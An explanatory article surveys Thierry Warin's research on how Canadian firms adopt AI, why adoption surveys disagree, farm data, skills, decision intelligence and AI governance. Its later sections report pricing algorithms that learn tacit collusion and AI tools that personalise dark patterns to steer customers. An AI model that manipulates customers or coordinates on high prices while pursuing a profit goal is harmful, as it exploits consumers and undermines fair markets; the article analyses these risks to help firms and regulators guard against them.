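# Thierry Warin on how firms adopt and govern AI

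## Who Thierry Warin is and how far Canadian firms have adopted AI

Thierry Warin is an economist and data scientist at HEC Montréal, a business school in Quebec. Part of his work is about what a company needs before it can benefit from artificial intelligence (AI), how it can control the technology, and what governments can do to help or restrain it. He addresses these questions across reports and articles on digital skills, farming, pricing algorithms, regulation and corporate reporting. Most of these are co-written, and no single one covers all the questions.

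Thierry Warin directs the Department of International Business at HEC Montréal and holds a professorship there in data science for international business, according to the school's page *Thierry Warin*. He is also a principal investigator at CIRANO, a Montreal research centre on organizations and public policy that publishes much of his work. According to the biography on CIRANO's page *Thierry Warin*, he has a doctorate in monetary economics and finance from ESSEC, a French business school, and previously held posts at Middlebury College, Polytechnique Montréal and the Raleigh campus of SKEMA Business School, where he founded a research lab on AI.

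Warin came to AI from the economics of the euro. *Details about Thierry Warin*, his page in the EconPapers index of economics research, lists publications from 2000 onward. Those from the first decade are mostly about tax competition, migration and the Stability and Growth Pact, the European Union's rules on government deficits. An overview of big data appeared in 2014, and AI is a regular subject from about 2019. His 2025 working papers still include several on Canada–US trade and on manufacturing around the Great Lakes. CIRANO describes international economics as his field and data science as his main method. He also uses data science outside economics, and one of his recent articles describes a dataset of Tiger Woods's press conferences.

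CIRANO is a private non-profit funded by membership dues, an infrastructure grant from the Quebec government and its research teams' contracts, according to the notice at the front of Warin's *Vers une économie de données* (2023). Its listed partners include Quebec's finance ministry, the Bank of Canada and the Business Development Bank of Canada (BDC), a federal bank for entrepreneurs. The two banks also run surveys of AI in firms. Authors alone are responsible for what they publish through CIRANO, so a CIRANO paper on AI does not represent the centre's position, and does not necessarily represent Warin's.

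The same caution applies to Obvia, a research network that Quebec funds to study the effects of AI and digital technology on society. Obvia does work with industry. Its report *Action IA* covers a day in June 2024 when nearly a hundred people from companies, universities and public bodies met in Montreal to discuss responsible AI adoption. Warin's documented role in the network is narrower. CIRANO names him as one of five people on the project for Obvia's barometer, alongside Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin, Christophe Mondin, Lyse Langlois and Peter Szewczyk. The barometer surveys the public's hopes and fears about AI, so it is not evidence of what firms do.

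### The writings that bear on AI in firms

Warin's texts most relevant to what firms need are about data and skills. In 2020 he co-wrote a CIRANO report on digital technology in farming with five others, led by Annie Royer. He worked with Benoit Aubert, Simon Bourdeau, Thibault Sénegas and Jeremy Schneider on a larger project about digital skills in Quebec and Canadian jobs, which produced reports in 2023 and 2024. In 2023 he also published an article with Lorien Pratt and Christophe Bisson on bringing data science into strategic decisions.

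His work on the risks of AI has a different set of co-authors, above all Frédéric Marty and Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin. He and Marty wrote in 2019 about AI on online platforms, and later about algorithmic collusion, in which pricing programs keep prices high. The three of them and Eva Thelisson published papers on the manipulation of markets and consumers in 2020 and 2022. The 2022 paper deals with self-regulation, the controls that a firm places on its own AI systems without being legally required to. In 2025, he, Marty and de Marcellis-Warin published a text on risk-based regulation, under which legal duties grow with the harm that a use of AI could cause. Another 2025 text, written with Anne-Marie Hubert, de Marcellis-Warin and Tania Saba, connects AI governance to sustainability disclosure, a firm's published reporting on environmental, social and governance matters.

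None of these is a study of AI in small firms. EconPapers lists no such title for Warin up to February 2026, and his only title there that mentions small firms is a 2011 report on the environment and chemical products. CIRANO has published work on the subject by other authors. Taherizadeh and Beaudry (2022), in *Vers une meilleure compréhension de la transformation numérique optimisée par l'IA*, used 27 interviews and other material to sort Canadian manufacturers by how far they had brought AI into their work. De Marcellis-Warin (2022), writing alone, discussed skills as a condition for adoption in *Rehausser le niveau de connaissances et de compétences en IA*. Her surname makes it easy to misattribute this second work to Thierry Warin.

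The 2023 paper comes closest to a statement by Warin alone. Quebec's finance minister had asked experts how to close the wealth gap between the province and its main trading partners. Warin answered that the large investments in AI were an important first stage, and proposed that the second should be helping firms move to business models that run on data. He divides data science into mathematics, computing and fields of application, and writes that people often mean the first two when they speak of AI. He would give priority to the third. In his example, farmers cannot undo their planting when prices change, so forecasts they receive before planting are worth more than later price signals.

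The paper is a policy proposal and does not measure how many firms have reached either stage. If its argument is right, a company that has bought an AI tool but otherwise carries on as before has taken only the first step, so a count of AI users will not show how many firms have taken the second.

### What counts as adoption

A firm adopts AI when it uses it to produce goods or deliver services. An employee privately asking a chatbot to shorten an email does not count as adoption by the firm.

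In Canadian statistics, a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) usually has fewer than 500 employees. Cukier and Blanchette (2026) report in *AI in Action for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* that SMEs make up 99.8% of Canadian businesses and employ about 63.7% of the private-sector workforce. The national percentage of firms using AI therefore reflects SMEs almost entirely. It is a poor guide to how many people work for a company that uses AI, because it counts a bakery with three staff the same as a bank.

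Organizational readiness covers the data, skills, equipment and decision procedures that a firm needs before AI is useful to it. Statistics Canada's *Artificial intelligence adoption and productivity in Canadian firms* (2026) summarizes a study by Li and Liu of much the same thing, called "complementary capabilities". Some Canadian firms are presumably using AI with little of this readiness. In June 2026, BDC's *The Digital Transformation of SMEs in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reported that three in ten Canadian businesses were using generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. Yet only 23% of SMEs scored high or very high on digital maturity, BDC's term for the ability to use technology in a structured, integrated and effective way.

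### How many firms use AI

In the newest official figures, 19.2% of Canadian businesses told Statistics Canada in April and early May 2026 that they had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous 12 months. The share has tripled in two years, from 6.1% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025 and 19.2% in 2026. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) is based on 9,251 responses from a random sample of 21,105, weighted to represent all businesses with employees.

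*Artificial intelligence in Québec businesses*, from the Institut de la statistique du Québec, puts AI adoption among Quebec firms at 12.7% for the year to the second quarter of 2025. The national rate was 12.2%, and a half-point difference in a sample survey is too small to show that Quebec was ahead.

Differences between industries are far larger than that. In 2026 the rate was 42.3% in information and cultural industries and 40.4% in finance and insurance, against 9.2% in construction and 4.5% in agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting. That last group, which uses AI least, includes farming, the sector Warin chose to show what data could do. Urban businesses (21.0%) were about twice as likely as rural ones (9.9%) to use AI, and firms more than 20 years old were less likely to use it than younger ones.

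Firms have also changed how they use AI. Data analytics overtook text analytics as the most common use, at 36.6% of adopters, and the share of adopters with AI-based decision-making systems rose from 5.7% to 13.7% in a year.

Among firms with 100 or more employees, 27.8% used AI, compared with 19.9% of those with one to four. Both rates are above the overall 19.2%, so the average rate among firms with 5 to 99 employees must be lower than that of even the smallest firms.

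Much of the remaining gap reflects whether owners see any use for AI. Among the smallest firms, 41.4% said AI was not relevant to their business, compared with 21.3% of the largest. If we exclude those firms and assume that no AI user gave that answer, the adoption rates are about 34% for the smallest firms and 35% for the largest. This is a rough estimate, and "not relevant" is ambiguous, since a roofer could give that answer after looking into AI and finding no use for it, or without ever having looked. Still, the estimate suggests that small firms that see a use for AI adopt it about as often as large ones do.

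Firms have also underestimated their future use of AI. Bryan, Sood and Johnston (2025), in *Analyse de l'utilisation prévue de l'intelligence artificielle par les entreprises au Canada*, found that 14.5% of firms surveyed in July and early August 2025 expected to use AI over the next 12 months, a figure that can include firms already using it. By the following spring, 19.2% had used it. The year before, 10.6% expected to use it and 12.2% did. The respondents differ from one survey to the next and the periods do not line up exactly, but use exceeded expectations both times. One possible reason is that AI is often added to software a firm already has, without anybody deciding to adopt it.

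### Why the surveys disagree

Other organizations publish much higher rates than Statistics Canada. Blanchette (2026), in *Bridging the AI Skills Gap in Small and Medium-Sized Organizations in Canada*, cites figures for SMEs from 12.2% to 71%. The Conseil du patronat du Québec, the province's employers' council, uses a figure from IBM in its *Étude sur l'impact de l'intelligence artificielle sur les entreprises au Québec* (2024). The news site Western Standard has reported another from a survey for the federal Privacy Commissioner.

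| Who measured | Year | What counted as use | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics Canada | 2024 | AI in producing goods or delivering services | 6.1% |
| Statistics Canada | 2025 | The same | 12.2% |
| Statistics Canada | 2026 | The same | 19.2% |
| Privacy Commissioner, in Western Standard | 2025 | AI for business operations | 16% |
| BDC | 2026 | Generative AI | About 30% |
| BDC, in Blanchette | 2024 | AI, with no examples given | 39% |
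| BDC, in Blanchette | 2024 | AI, with examples given | 66% |
| IBM, in Conseil du patronat du Québec | 2024 | AI and automation | 61% |
| Microsoft, in Blanchette | Not stated | AI and generative AI tools, broadly | 71% |

The wording of the question explains most of the difference in reported adoption rates. The clearest evidence is BDC's 2024 survey, in which the rate rose by 27 points once the interviewers gave examples of AI. That matches the headline of BDC's 2024 press release, that 27% of businesses used AI tools without knowing it. Statistics Canada's wording leaves respondents to judge whether their use of AI counts. In the Privacy Commissioner's survey, the most common use among adopters was research and drafting documents. A consultant who drafts with AI is plainly using it to deliver a service, but a builder who drafts a quote with it may well answer no, which could explain some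 of the gap between professional services and construction.

A survey that reached mainly large companies would also produce a higher adoption rate, but firm size alone cannot explain IBM's 61% in 2024, because even the largest size class in Statistics Canada's survey was at 27.8% two years later. That class starts at 100 employees and so combines medium-sized and large firms, which prevents calculating an exact rate for SMEs from the published breakdown.

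The Bank of Canada asked business leaders special questions about AI in December 2025. *Survey Evidence on Firm AI Adoption and its Implications* reports that personal use among them was widespread, while adoption for production remained limited. Wyonch (2026) similarly finds in *From Hype to Output* that Canadian businesses have not matched individual Canadians' heavy use of generative AI. A manager who uses a chatbot every day could truthfully answer yes to a loosely worded question about AI at the company and no to Statistics Canada's question. The agency studies employees separately, as in Hahmann and Lovei's (2026) profile of AI users at work, *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle en milieu de travail*.

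Statistics Canada's series is the best available measure of whether firms use AI in production, because it has kept the same definition for three years and uses a random sample. It probably misses some use that owners do not recognize as AI. Taherizadeh and Beaudry saw a similar difficulty in 2022 and proposed indirect indicators of AI adoption as a more realistic measure for SMEs.

The choice of measure now has political consequences. The federal strategy of June 4, 2026 aims to raise business adoption from roughly 12% to 60% by 2034, as Dippel (2026) describes in *Canada Doesn't Need to Win the AI Race*. A week later, Statistics Canada published the 19.2% figure, which made the 12% starting point out of date. SMEs had already passed 60% in 2024 according to BDC's question with examples, but reaching 60% on Statistics Canada's measure would require adoption by every firm that did not dismiss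 AI as irrelevant in 2026. The agency plans to publish new business statistics on AI from 2027 through a measurement program called TechStat.

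## What firms need before they can use AI, and what holds them back

Warin has co-written research on each part of organizational readiness. The research on data and equipment is about farms, the research on skills is about job advertisements, and the research on decisions proposes a method.

### Data and equipment on Quebec farms

Quebec's farms are mostly very small businesses, with 28,000 farms accounting for about 57,000 jobs, including support activities. Some already produce a great deal of data. Lactanet, a Canadian centre of expertise in dairy farming, can collect up to 20,000 data points a year on a single cow, according to Royer, de Marcellis-Warin and colleagues (2020), in *La révolution numérique appliquée à l'agriculture au Québec*. Warin co-wrote both that book chapter and the longer CIRANO study it draws on, *Les enjeux du numérique dans le secteur agricole* (2020).

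The team reviewed the literature and interviewed more than twenty farmers, suppliers, researchers and officials. In 2019, 121 dairy farmers, 46 grain growers and 47 greenhouse growers answered the team's online survey. Farmers chose whether to take part, so the sample probably overrepresents those already comfortable with digital tools. The study predates generative AI, and many of the tools it covers, such as GPS and temperature sensors, work without AI.

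About three-quarters of the dairy and grain farmers used digital technology on at least part of the farm, as did 56% of the greenhouse growers. Statistics Canada put the AI adoption rate in agriculture and related industries at 4.5% in 2026. The samples are not comparable, but the contrast suggests that a farm can own a lot of digital equipment without using AI.

The table shows the share of farmers who called each obstacle a strong constraint.

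| Obstacle | Dairy | Greenhouse | Grain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase cost | 61% | 62% | 65% |
| Maintenance cost | 49% | Not given | 48% |
| Constantly changing technology | 28% | 38% | 46% |
| Uncertain profitability | 27% | 30% | 35% |
| Incompatible equipment | 21% | 30% | Not given |

Cost is the first concern everywhere, but farmers wanted to know how many animals or how much land they would need before a technology paid for itself. Quebec's farms are small, so they spread the same cost over less output. Their buildings can also be an obstacle. Milking robots need cows that can walk around freely, and in 2018 only 14% of the province's dairy farms housed them that way. The others might have to rebuild their barns before they could install the robots.

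Almost all interviewees named poor rural internet connections as the main obstacle. Most of the surveyed farmers were satisfied with their connections, though about one in five dairy farmers had serious problems. Because the survey was online, it was less likely to reach farmers with bad connections, so the interviewees may have been closer to the truth.

Equipment from different makers often cannot exchange data. Among both grain and greenhouse growers, 46% bought from a single supplier to avoid this problem. Using one supplier makes the data easier to use but harder to take elsewhere, and half of the dairy farmers saw a risk of losing autonomy to their suppliers. Contracts do not always settle who owns the data. In all three groups, a large majority felt they were not using their technology to its full potential.

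Most of the study's recommendations came from the people Royer and colleagues interviewed, who wanted the Quebec government to fund studies of profitability, train farm advisers, extend internet service and settle who owns farm data. Interviewees thought equipping farms was more urgent than regulating. The researchers' own advice is mostly about platforms where farms pool their data, since one farm may have too little for a useful analysis. They argue that farmers will take part only if they know what they stand to gain, and that a platform needs governance that farmers trust. They also found that such projects may not last. AgroIT, a European platform with €2.5 million from the European Commission, ended in 2016, and they could find no recent sign of it.

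Warin, Royer, de Marcellis-Warin and Ingrid Peignier also have a CIRANO project on what AI means for the bio-food sectors, which would be the natural update. In November 2026, CIRANO's page on Warin listed no publication for this project, although it linked reports for several others.

### Digital skills in job advertisements

*Évaluation des compétences numériques dans les emplois au Québec et au Canada* (Aubert, Bourdeau and colleagues, 2024) analyzes job advertisements to find out which digital skills employers are looking for. An earlier version with the same title (Aubert, Warin and colleagues, 2023) reached much the same conclusions.

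The team collected 10,990 job advertisements from Indeed in October 2022, covering 11 Canadian cities, five of them in Quebec. They removed filler words and counted the short word sequences that remained, such as "Microsoft Office". They sorted the terms into tasks, general abilities and technologies, and divided the technologies into office tools and more advanced ones, such as AI or the programming language Python.

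They also scored how distinctive each term was of a city by taking its share of all the words in that city's advertisements and subtracting its share in the other cities. If "Python" made up 5 of every 10,000 words in Toronto and 2 of every 10,000 in the other cities, its score for Toronto would be 0.0003. A positive score means that a term is used more in that city than elsewhere, even if other terms are more common there.

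Only about a third of the advertisements mentioned any technology (35% of those in English and 29% in French). Among the English ones, the share was 33% in Quebec and 36% in the rest of Canada. According to the report's chart, 21.5% of English advertisements and 17.5% of French ones mentioned technologies beyond office tools. The report's text, however, describes this share, about 20%, as a share of only the advertisements that mention a technology, which would mean that roughly 7% of all advertisements mentioned these more advanced tools.

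The authors had expected to see Python and data analysis everywhere but mostly found Microsoft Office, often in advertisements for customer service jobs. They infer that many available workers lack basic digital skills, since employers would otherwise have no reason to ask for them. That is plausible, though some employers may list Office out of habit. The authors suggest that advanced skills are rarely requested because companies may recruit specialists directly from universities or may not see how such skills could help them.

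The evidence that Quebec is behind is weak. Aubert and colleagues write that the province seems to lag slightly, but they conclude that they cannot establish significant differences between cities in how they adopt AI and digital transformation. Some of their search terms are also ambiguous, such as "communication", which they count as an office technology, and "language" and "vision", which they count as advanced ones.

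These results provide little evidence about skills inside small firms. The sample leaves out small towns, and the biggest job advertisers included staffing agencies, Walmart and the Canadian Armed Forces. Advertisements also cannot show what current employees know, and Blanchette reports that 72% of microbusinesses rely on existing staff to implement AI, while only 12% hire specialists.

Aubert and colleagues recommend raising basic skills in every kind of job, including those employers usually regard as unskilled, alongside advanced training in growing fields. They point out that doing this through online courses is difficult because people need some digital skills to follow them.

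### From a prediction to a decision

Pratt, Bisson and Warin (2023), in *Bringing advanced technology to strategic decision-making*, argue that data and analytics are necessary for better strategic decisions but not sufficient. They think organizations that want to be "data-driven" are actually looking for a better way to explore possible futures. They propose a method and a software architecture that together combine data science with decision intelligence, a discipline concerned with how actions lead to outcomes.

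Pratt and Malcolm (2023), in *The Decision Intelligence Handbook*, turn decision intelligence into a working procedure. Warin is not an author of the handbook, and its steps may differ in detail from those of the article. The main tool is a causal decision diagram, a drawing that connects actions to results. In the handbook's order of work, a team goes through these steps:

1. Agree on the outcomes it wants.
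2. List the levers, meaning the things it can change.
3. Trace the intermediate effects that connect levers to outcomes.
4. Add the externals, which affect the outcome but are outside its control.
5. Look for data on each connection. The chapter on decision modelling has the team ask how a change at one end affects the other.

Suppose a small garden shop has to order all its Christmas wreaths in November. The outcome it wants is a good profit for the season. Its levers are the number of wreaths, the selling price and the terms it negotiates with the supplier. The externals include the weather and what competitors do. Price and weather affect demand, and sales equal demand or stock, whichever is smaller. The shop loses what it paid for any unsold wreaths.

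An AI forecast would help with one part of this diagram, demand. The obvious data to use are last year's sales, but if the shop sold out, those figures show only how many wreaths it had, and demand may have been higher.

Say the forecast gives a 30% chance of selling up to 60 wreaths, a 40% chance of 100 and a 30% chance of 140, for an average of 100. Each sells for $40. If the shop orders 140 at $10 each, it earns $1,000, $2,600 or $4,200 depending on demand, and weighting these by their probabilities gives an expected profit of $2,600. The same calculation for other orders and a higher purchase price gives:

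| Wreaths ordered | Expected profit at $10 each | Expected profit at $30 each |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | $1,800 | $600 |
| 100 | $2,520 | $520 |
| 140 | $2,600 | −$200 |

The shop should order 140 wreaths if they are cheap and 60 if they are expensive. Ordering the forecast 100 is a mistake in both cases.

In its instructions for drawing such diagrams, the Uncertainty Project recommends checking which missing information would make the most difference. At $30 a wreath, a perfect forecast would raise the expected profit from $600 to $1,000, because the shop could order exactly what it would sell. But a supplier who took back unsold wreaths for a full refund would raise it by the same amount, and the owner might need only a phone call to arrange that.

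After the season, the owner can compare each part of the diagram with what happened. Pratt and Malcolm identify nine places where data can inform a diagram before the decision and seven where it can help track the results. A wreath order doesn't need all sixteen, and a small firm could work through the useful ones on a sheet of paper.

There is less evidence that the method improves decisions. *How Decision Intelligence Integrates Forecasting, AI, and Data into Complex Decisions* (Pratt, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) describes an application in agriculture, but an example from the method's developers does not show that firms that use the method do better than others.

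### What manufacturers and other small firms report

Taherizadeh and Beaudry heard about many of the same difficulties from manufacturers and AI companies, mostly around Montreal and Toronto. They list seven barriers:

- Firms must build up their data before AI can help.
- Managers are used to deciding from experience alone.
- Firms feel no urgency.
- Much of the work is out of sight, like the submerged part of an iceberg.
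- Departments and their systems operate separately.
- Funding is hard to arrange.
- Machine-learning experts are scarce and expensive.

Cost, separate systems and missing skills were also obstacles on the farms. The manufacturing study gives more weight to habits and organization, perhaps because its interviewees included people who had tried to bring AI into a whole company. One worked for a mid-sized maker of precision aircraft parts that had spent about ten years connecting its machines and software. Two years later, the new system was holding back the company's growth and was being rebuilt.

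Taherizadeh and Beaudry also sort firms into four types: the Wishful, the Achievers, the Leaders and the Visionaries. The first two use AI in individual projects, and their workforces tend to grow as productivity rises. Leaders and Visionaries use it across the company, and their productivity gains tend to come with job losses. The typology is based on 27 interviews, so it is better read as a description of stages than as a forecast of employment.

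Their advice to build up data first is hard to reconcile with Pratt's method, in which the team maps the decision before looking for data. The aircraft supplier needed records of every part it made, so a broad data system made sense. Starting from a decision seems safer for most small firms, because they cannot spend ten years collecting data that may turn out to be useless. Royer and colleagues likewise warn that not all the data in a large collection will be useful for decisions.

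In a 2025 survey by the Diversity Institute and Memorial University, cited by Blanchette, the most common reason SMEs gave for not adopting AI was that they saw no need for it, ahead of cost and complexity. The survey was still awaiting publication, so its methods are hard to judge, but many very small firms also told Statistics Canada that AI was not relevant to them. The result also resembles the lack of urgency that Taherizadeh and Beaudry found.

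The farmers may have put cost first because most of them already used digital equipment and knew what it cost. A business that sees no use for AI has no reason to look into its cost. Blanchette concludes that SMEs need to learn about the benefits. Some do, but others may be right that they have no use for AI, such as a wreath seller whose real problem is the supplier's refund policy.

### Which obstacles cheap AI tools have lowered

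Taherizadeh and Beaudry's interviewees complained about clients who thought adding AI was like buying another computer. That comparison is now nearly accurate for drafting, translation or summarizing, because a firm can subscribe to a chatbot without training a model or hiring a machine-learning expert. Blanchette estimates that up to 40% of SMEs may be using AI unknowingly through everyday business software.

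The shortage of advanced skills matters less too, because an AI system can write a spreadsheet formula or a Python program on request. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can clean up inconsistent records and write code to connect two incompatible systems, which small firms used to need a programmer to do. But someone still has to notice when the output is wrong, and training is rare. Fewer than one in ten SMEs report access to formal AI training, and nearly half of employees who use AI tools receive none.

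Cheap software helps a firm much less if the firm never recorded the data it needs. If a garden shop didn't count the customers who left without a wreath, a chatbot can't recover that number. A cheaper subscription also doesn't pay for sensors or a new barn, so the cost of adopting AI has fallen much further for an accountant than for a dairy farmer.

Dependence on suppliers may even have grown. A firm that keeps its records and working instructions inside one company's AI product is in much the same position as the growers who bought all their equipment from one maker. Before signing up, a firm should find out how it would get its data back.

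## How firms can control and report the risks of AI

Even a firm with good data and skilled staff needs customers and employees to accept its use of AI, and many people are wary. *Balancing risks and benefits* (Kouloukoui, De Marcellis-Warin and Warin, 2025) compares surveys of 1,013 people in 2018 and 1,000 in 2021 with about 7.5 million tweets from the same period. The 2018 survey is probably the barometer described in CIRANO's *Intelligence artificielle* (2018), which polled a representative sample of 1,013 Quebecers that April. Obvia's barometer covers similar topics.

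Large majorities were concerned about changes to people's work (89%), privacy (87%), cyberattacks (87%), less human service (86%) and job losses (82%). Only 23% accepted connected devices, and 13% trusted the government to manage privacy. Twitter users also raised ethical concerns about algorithms. They are not typical of the population, so their tweets are better evidence of what worries people than of how many are worried. Perceptions of AI's benefits improved modestly over the period.

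These data predate ChatGPT, and worry has not stopped people from using AI. More than half of Quebec's internet users now use a generative AI tool, according to Université Laval's *Plus de la moitié des internautes du Québec utilisent un outil d'intelligence* (2026). Among those who had heard of such tools but never used them, 52% preferred dealing with humans and 41% did not want to share personal information. In Leger's 2025 poll, *Views on Artificial Intelligence*, 34% of Canadians called AI good for society and 36% called it harmful. A firm can therefore expect many of its customers to use AI and still object to a chatbot that replaces a human employee or asks for personal information.

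### How AI can manipulate customers

Consumers have reason to distrust some uses of AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulations* (De Marcellis-Warin, Marty and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways AI can harm them. It can narrow the choices they see, steer them into choices they would not otherwise make, or work out the most each person would pay and charge them that amount.

Much of the steering happens through "dark patterns", designs that exploit people's habits and biases. Some push people towards a purchase, such as a countdown timer or a claim that only two items are left. Others obstruct people, such as a subscription that takes one click to start but a long phone call to cancel. The paper cites an experiment on 1,762 Americans in which mild dark patterns raised acceptance of a data-protection plan from 11% to 26%, and aggressive ones to 42%.

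None of this requires AI, but AI can personalize it. A program can record what a customer clicks on, compare the customer with similar people, predict which message will work and choose when to show it. Marty and Warin (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, give the example of a shopper who looks at a product several times without buying. The program raises the price slightly on the next visit and warns that the price may soon go up again. A small shop could do something similar by accident if it lets an AI tool write and test its sales messages and tells the tool only to maximize sales.

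Marty and Warin see nothing wrong in principle with ordinary price changes, such as a hotel charging more on busy nights, which can encourage guests to come at quieter times. They are more critical of the "loyalty penalty", where a firm identifies customers who are unlikely to leave and charges them more than new ones.

Small firms can be deceived too. De Marcellis-Warin and colleagues discuss the US Federal Trade Commission's case against Zoom, which had advertised stronger encryption than it provided. Before the pandemic, most of Zoom's paying customers were small businesses and self-employed people. One commissioner pointed out that such customers rely on what a supplier tells them because they have no IT department to check it.

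### Counter-algorithms and self-regulation

Consumers can defend themselves with their own algorithms. Non-profit groups can collect data from many shoppers to detect manipulation, and individuals can use programs that send companies false signals about what the user wants. The tool Shadowbid lets a shopper set a maximum price for an item and buys it automatically once the price falls below that limit.

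De Marcellis-Warin and colleagues see a serious weakness in this approach, because the people most vulnerable to manipulation are often the least likely to notice it or to use such tools. A company can also choose mild tricks that work on inexperienced customers without annoying the well-informed ones who might complain. Large platforms also have far more data and computing power than any shopper's program.

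Warin and his three co-authors therefore also want firms to assess their own algorithms before the algorithms cause harm. In 2022 they modeled this on corporate social responsibility, because companies already use self-assessment and compliance programs to manage their social and environmental effects. Their 2020 paper proposes a score for how far a company's algorithms can be trusted, adapted from an index by the AI Transparency Institute. Co-author Eva Thelisson is affiliated with the institute, so an independent test of the index would be useful.

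A small firm could start with a few checks on its own website:

- Is every claim about stock or deadlines true?
- Can a customer cancel as easily as they signed up?
- Does the first price shown include all compulsory fees?
- Do long-standing customers pay more than new ones for the same thing?

To explain why a firm would adopt controls that reduce its sales, De Marcellis-Warin and colleagues point to legal risk, damage to reputation and investors who might withdraw their money. Apple, for instance, agreed in 2020 to pay $113 million to settle California's complaint about how it had managed iPhone batteries and performance.

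These pressures are much weaker on a small firm. Suppose a fake countdown timer earns a shop an extra $24,000 a year, with a 5% chance each year that somebody exposes it. Financially, removing the timer makes sense only if exposure would cost the shop more than $480,000. Most small shops don't have that much to lose, and few have outside investors who might object. A shop that depends on repeat customers has a better reason to be honest, because people who feel cheated may not come back even if nobody exposes the trick. But where customers buy once and can't tell that the timer is fake, self-regulation depends mostly on the owner's conscience, which is an argument for legal rules too.

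### How pricing programs can settle on high prices

Pricing software can harm customers without deceiving anyone. It is normally illegal for competing firms to agree to keep prices high, but most competition laws do not forbid them from each reaching the same high price independently. Economists call this tacit collusion, and the concern is that algorithms could make it more common.

It can happen in two main ways. In the first, the programs have data on each other's prices. Marty and Warin describe an experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which each program's only instruction was to maximize its own profit. The programs learned to keep prices high and to answer a rival's price cut with a short price war before returning to high prices, which left each program with little incentive to cut.

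In the second, the programs have no information about their rivals. A "bandit" algorithm, named after slot machines, tries different prices and increasingly uses the one that has earned the most. Suppose two bicycle-rental shops each use a bandit algorithm to choose between charging $50 and $40 a day. The table shows one shop's daily profit.

| | Rival charges $50 | Rival charges $40 |
|---|---|---|
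| Shop charges $50 | $1,000 | $400 |
| Shop charges $40 | $1,200 | $800 |

The shop earns more by charging $40, whatever its rival charges. If the programs test the two prices at random and independently, each records an average profit of $700 at $50 and $1,000 at $40. Both then set the price at $40, so customers pay the lower price.

Now suppose the programs happen to switch prices on the same days. Each records $1,000 at $50 and $800 at $40, so both choose $50. Neither program has any information about the other, or any data from days when only one of them cut its price. In this example, $50 still looks better as long as the rival has the same price on more than 80% of the days at each price.

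Research on bandits has found similar results. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, show that prices can end up above the competitive level when each firm's bandit acts as if it had no competitors. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, find that bandits often learn to behave as if they were colluding in a repeated game with the same structure as the bicycle example.

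Marty and Warin's own work on bandits is mostly about signals. *Deciphering Algorithmic Collusion* (Marty and Warin, 2023) describes a leading firm that raises its price during a quiet period, when it has few sales to lose. The higher price stays if rivals' programs follow; otherwise, the firm can reverse it. The paper includes a 2013 case in which some companies in Alberta's electricity market made their anonymous bids recognizable so that competitors could tell who was proposing a high price.

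They argue that bandits could make such coordination faster and harder for regulators to detect. In the 2023 paper, they support this by reasoning and say that simulations could demonstrate the difference in speed, but they report no simulation results. In their 2025 paper on pricing, they cite the later journal version for simulations in which bandits gradually synchronize on high prices. The argument also has a gap, because a basic bandit receives data only on its own profits. To detect a competitor's signal, it would also need competitors' prices, or would have to infer the signal from its own sales.

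Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi (2025), in *Algorithmic collusion and the minimum price Markov game*, another CIRANO paper, found that their pricing game was generally resistant to tacit coordination on high prices. Marty and Warin cite more worrying evidence from a real market. In a study of German petrol stations, profit margins rose by around 5% at stations using AI pricing, and local prices settled at a higher level as more stations adopted the same tool.

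### When a small firm buys the same tool as its rivals

Two shops that use the same pricing software are more likely to change their prices together, especially if the supplier uses the same settings for both. The supplier may also combine the shops' data and recommend prices that suit them as a group. US lawsuits allege that RealPage did this when its software recommended rents to competing landlords, and that this raised rents at least 5% above market rates.

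A small firm can't assume that the supplier alone is responsible. In the Eturas case, Lithuanian travel agencies used a booking system whose operator capped discounts at 3%. Agencies had to take extra technical steps to offer more. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that agencies that knew about the cap and did not object could be taking part in an illegal practice. That ruling doesn't bind Canadian courts, but Marty and Warin's general advice is for firms to check what a pricing supplier does with their data and set conditions in the contract.

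Before buying such a tool, an owner could ask the supplier:

1. Do any of my competitors use it?
2. Does it use their private data to set my prices, or mine to set theirs?
3. Does each client have a separate model?
4. Can I reject a recommended price, and does anything happen if I do?

It also makes sense to test a lower price now and then, at times the software did not choose. In the bicycle example, a few days at $40 while the rival stayed at $50 would reveal the $1,200 that the programs missed. The risk is greatest in markets with only a few sellers, such as two rental shops in a resort town. One café among two hundred has little influence on the price of coffee, whatever software it uses.

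A firm that benefits from high prices has little commercial reason to look into what causes them. Marty and Warin warn that if the firm published its algorithm, competitors could use the information to coordinate. A firm can more safely report who supervises the software, what checks the firm carries out and what it found.

### The Pledge and existing sustainability indicators

Warin's work on reporting is about AI in the workplace. Over 70 employers signed a pledge on trustworthy AI at work at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to UNI Global Union's *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025). The French Ministry of Labour's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025), the text of this pledge, contains six commitments and calls for companies to measure their progress. A working group was to propose a short list of indicators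 by September 2025, and companies' first self-assessments could then go to the 2026 G7 summit in France.

In *Aligning Sustainability Disclosure Standards with Trustworthy AI Governance* (2025), Hubert, De Marcellis-Warin and colleagues looked for indicators that companies could use. Two of Warin's co-authors, Hubert and Saba, also wrote a related Obvia report, *Shaping Human Capital Standards* (2025), with Myriam Bernet but without Warin.

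Hubert and colleagues found that existing sustainability indicators already cover many of the Pledge's themes but have critical gaps on the risks and opportunities of AI systems themselves. They suggest filling these gaps with the help of international standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI within an organization.

A restaurant chain with 80 employees, for example, might use AI to predict how busy it will be and to assign shifts. The middle column of the table uses the themes that Hubert and colleagues identify. The pairing of themes with commitments and the examples in the right column are illustrative.

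| Commitment in the Pledge | Existing indicators | What the chain could add about its scheduling AI |
|---|---|---|
| Social dialogue | Social dialogue, worker engagement | Whether staff were consulted, and what changed as a result |
| Investment in human capital | Training and skills | Training in how to use the system and challenge a schedule |
| Safety, health, autonomy and dignity | Health and safety, working conditions | Last-minute changes, rest between shifts, how often managers overrule the AI |
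| Non-discrimination | Absence of bias | How hours and late shifts are divided between groups |
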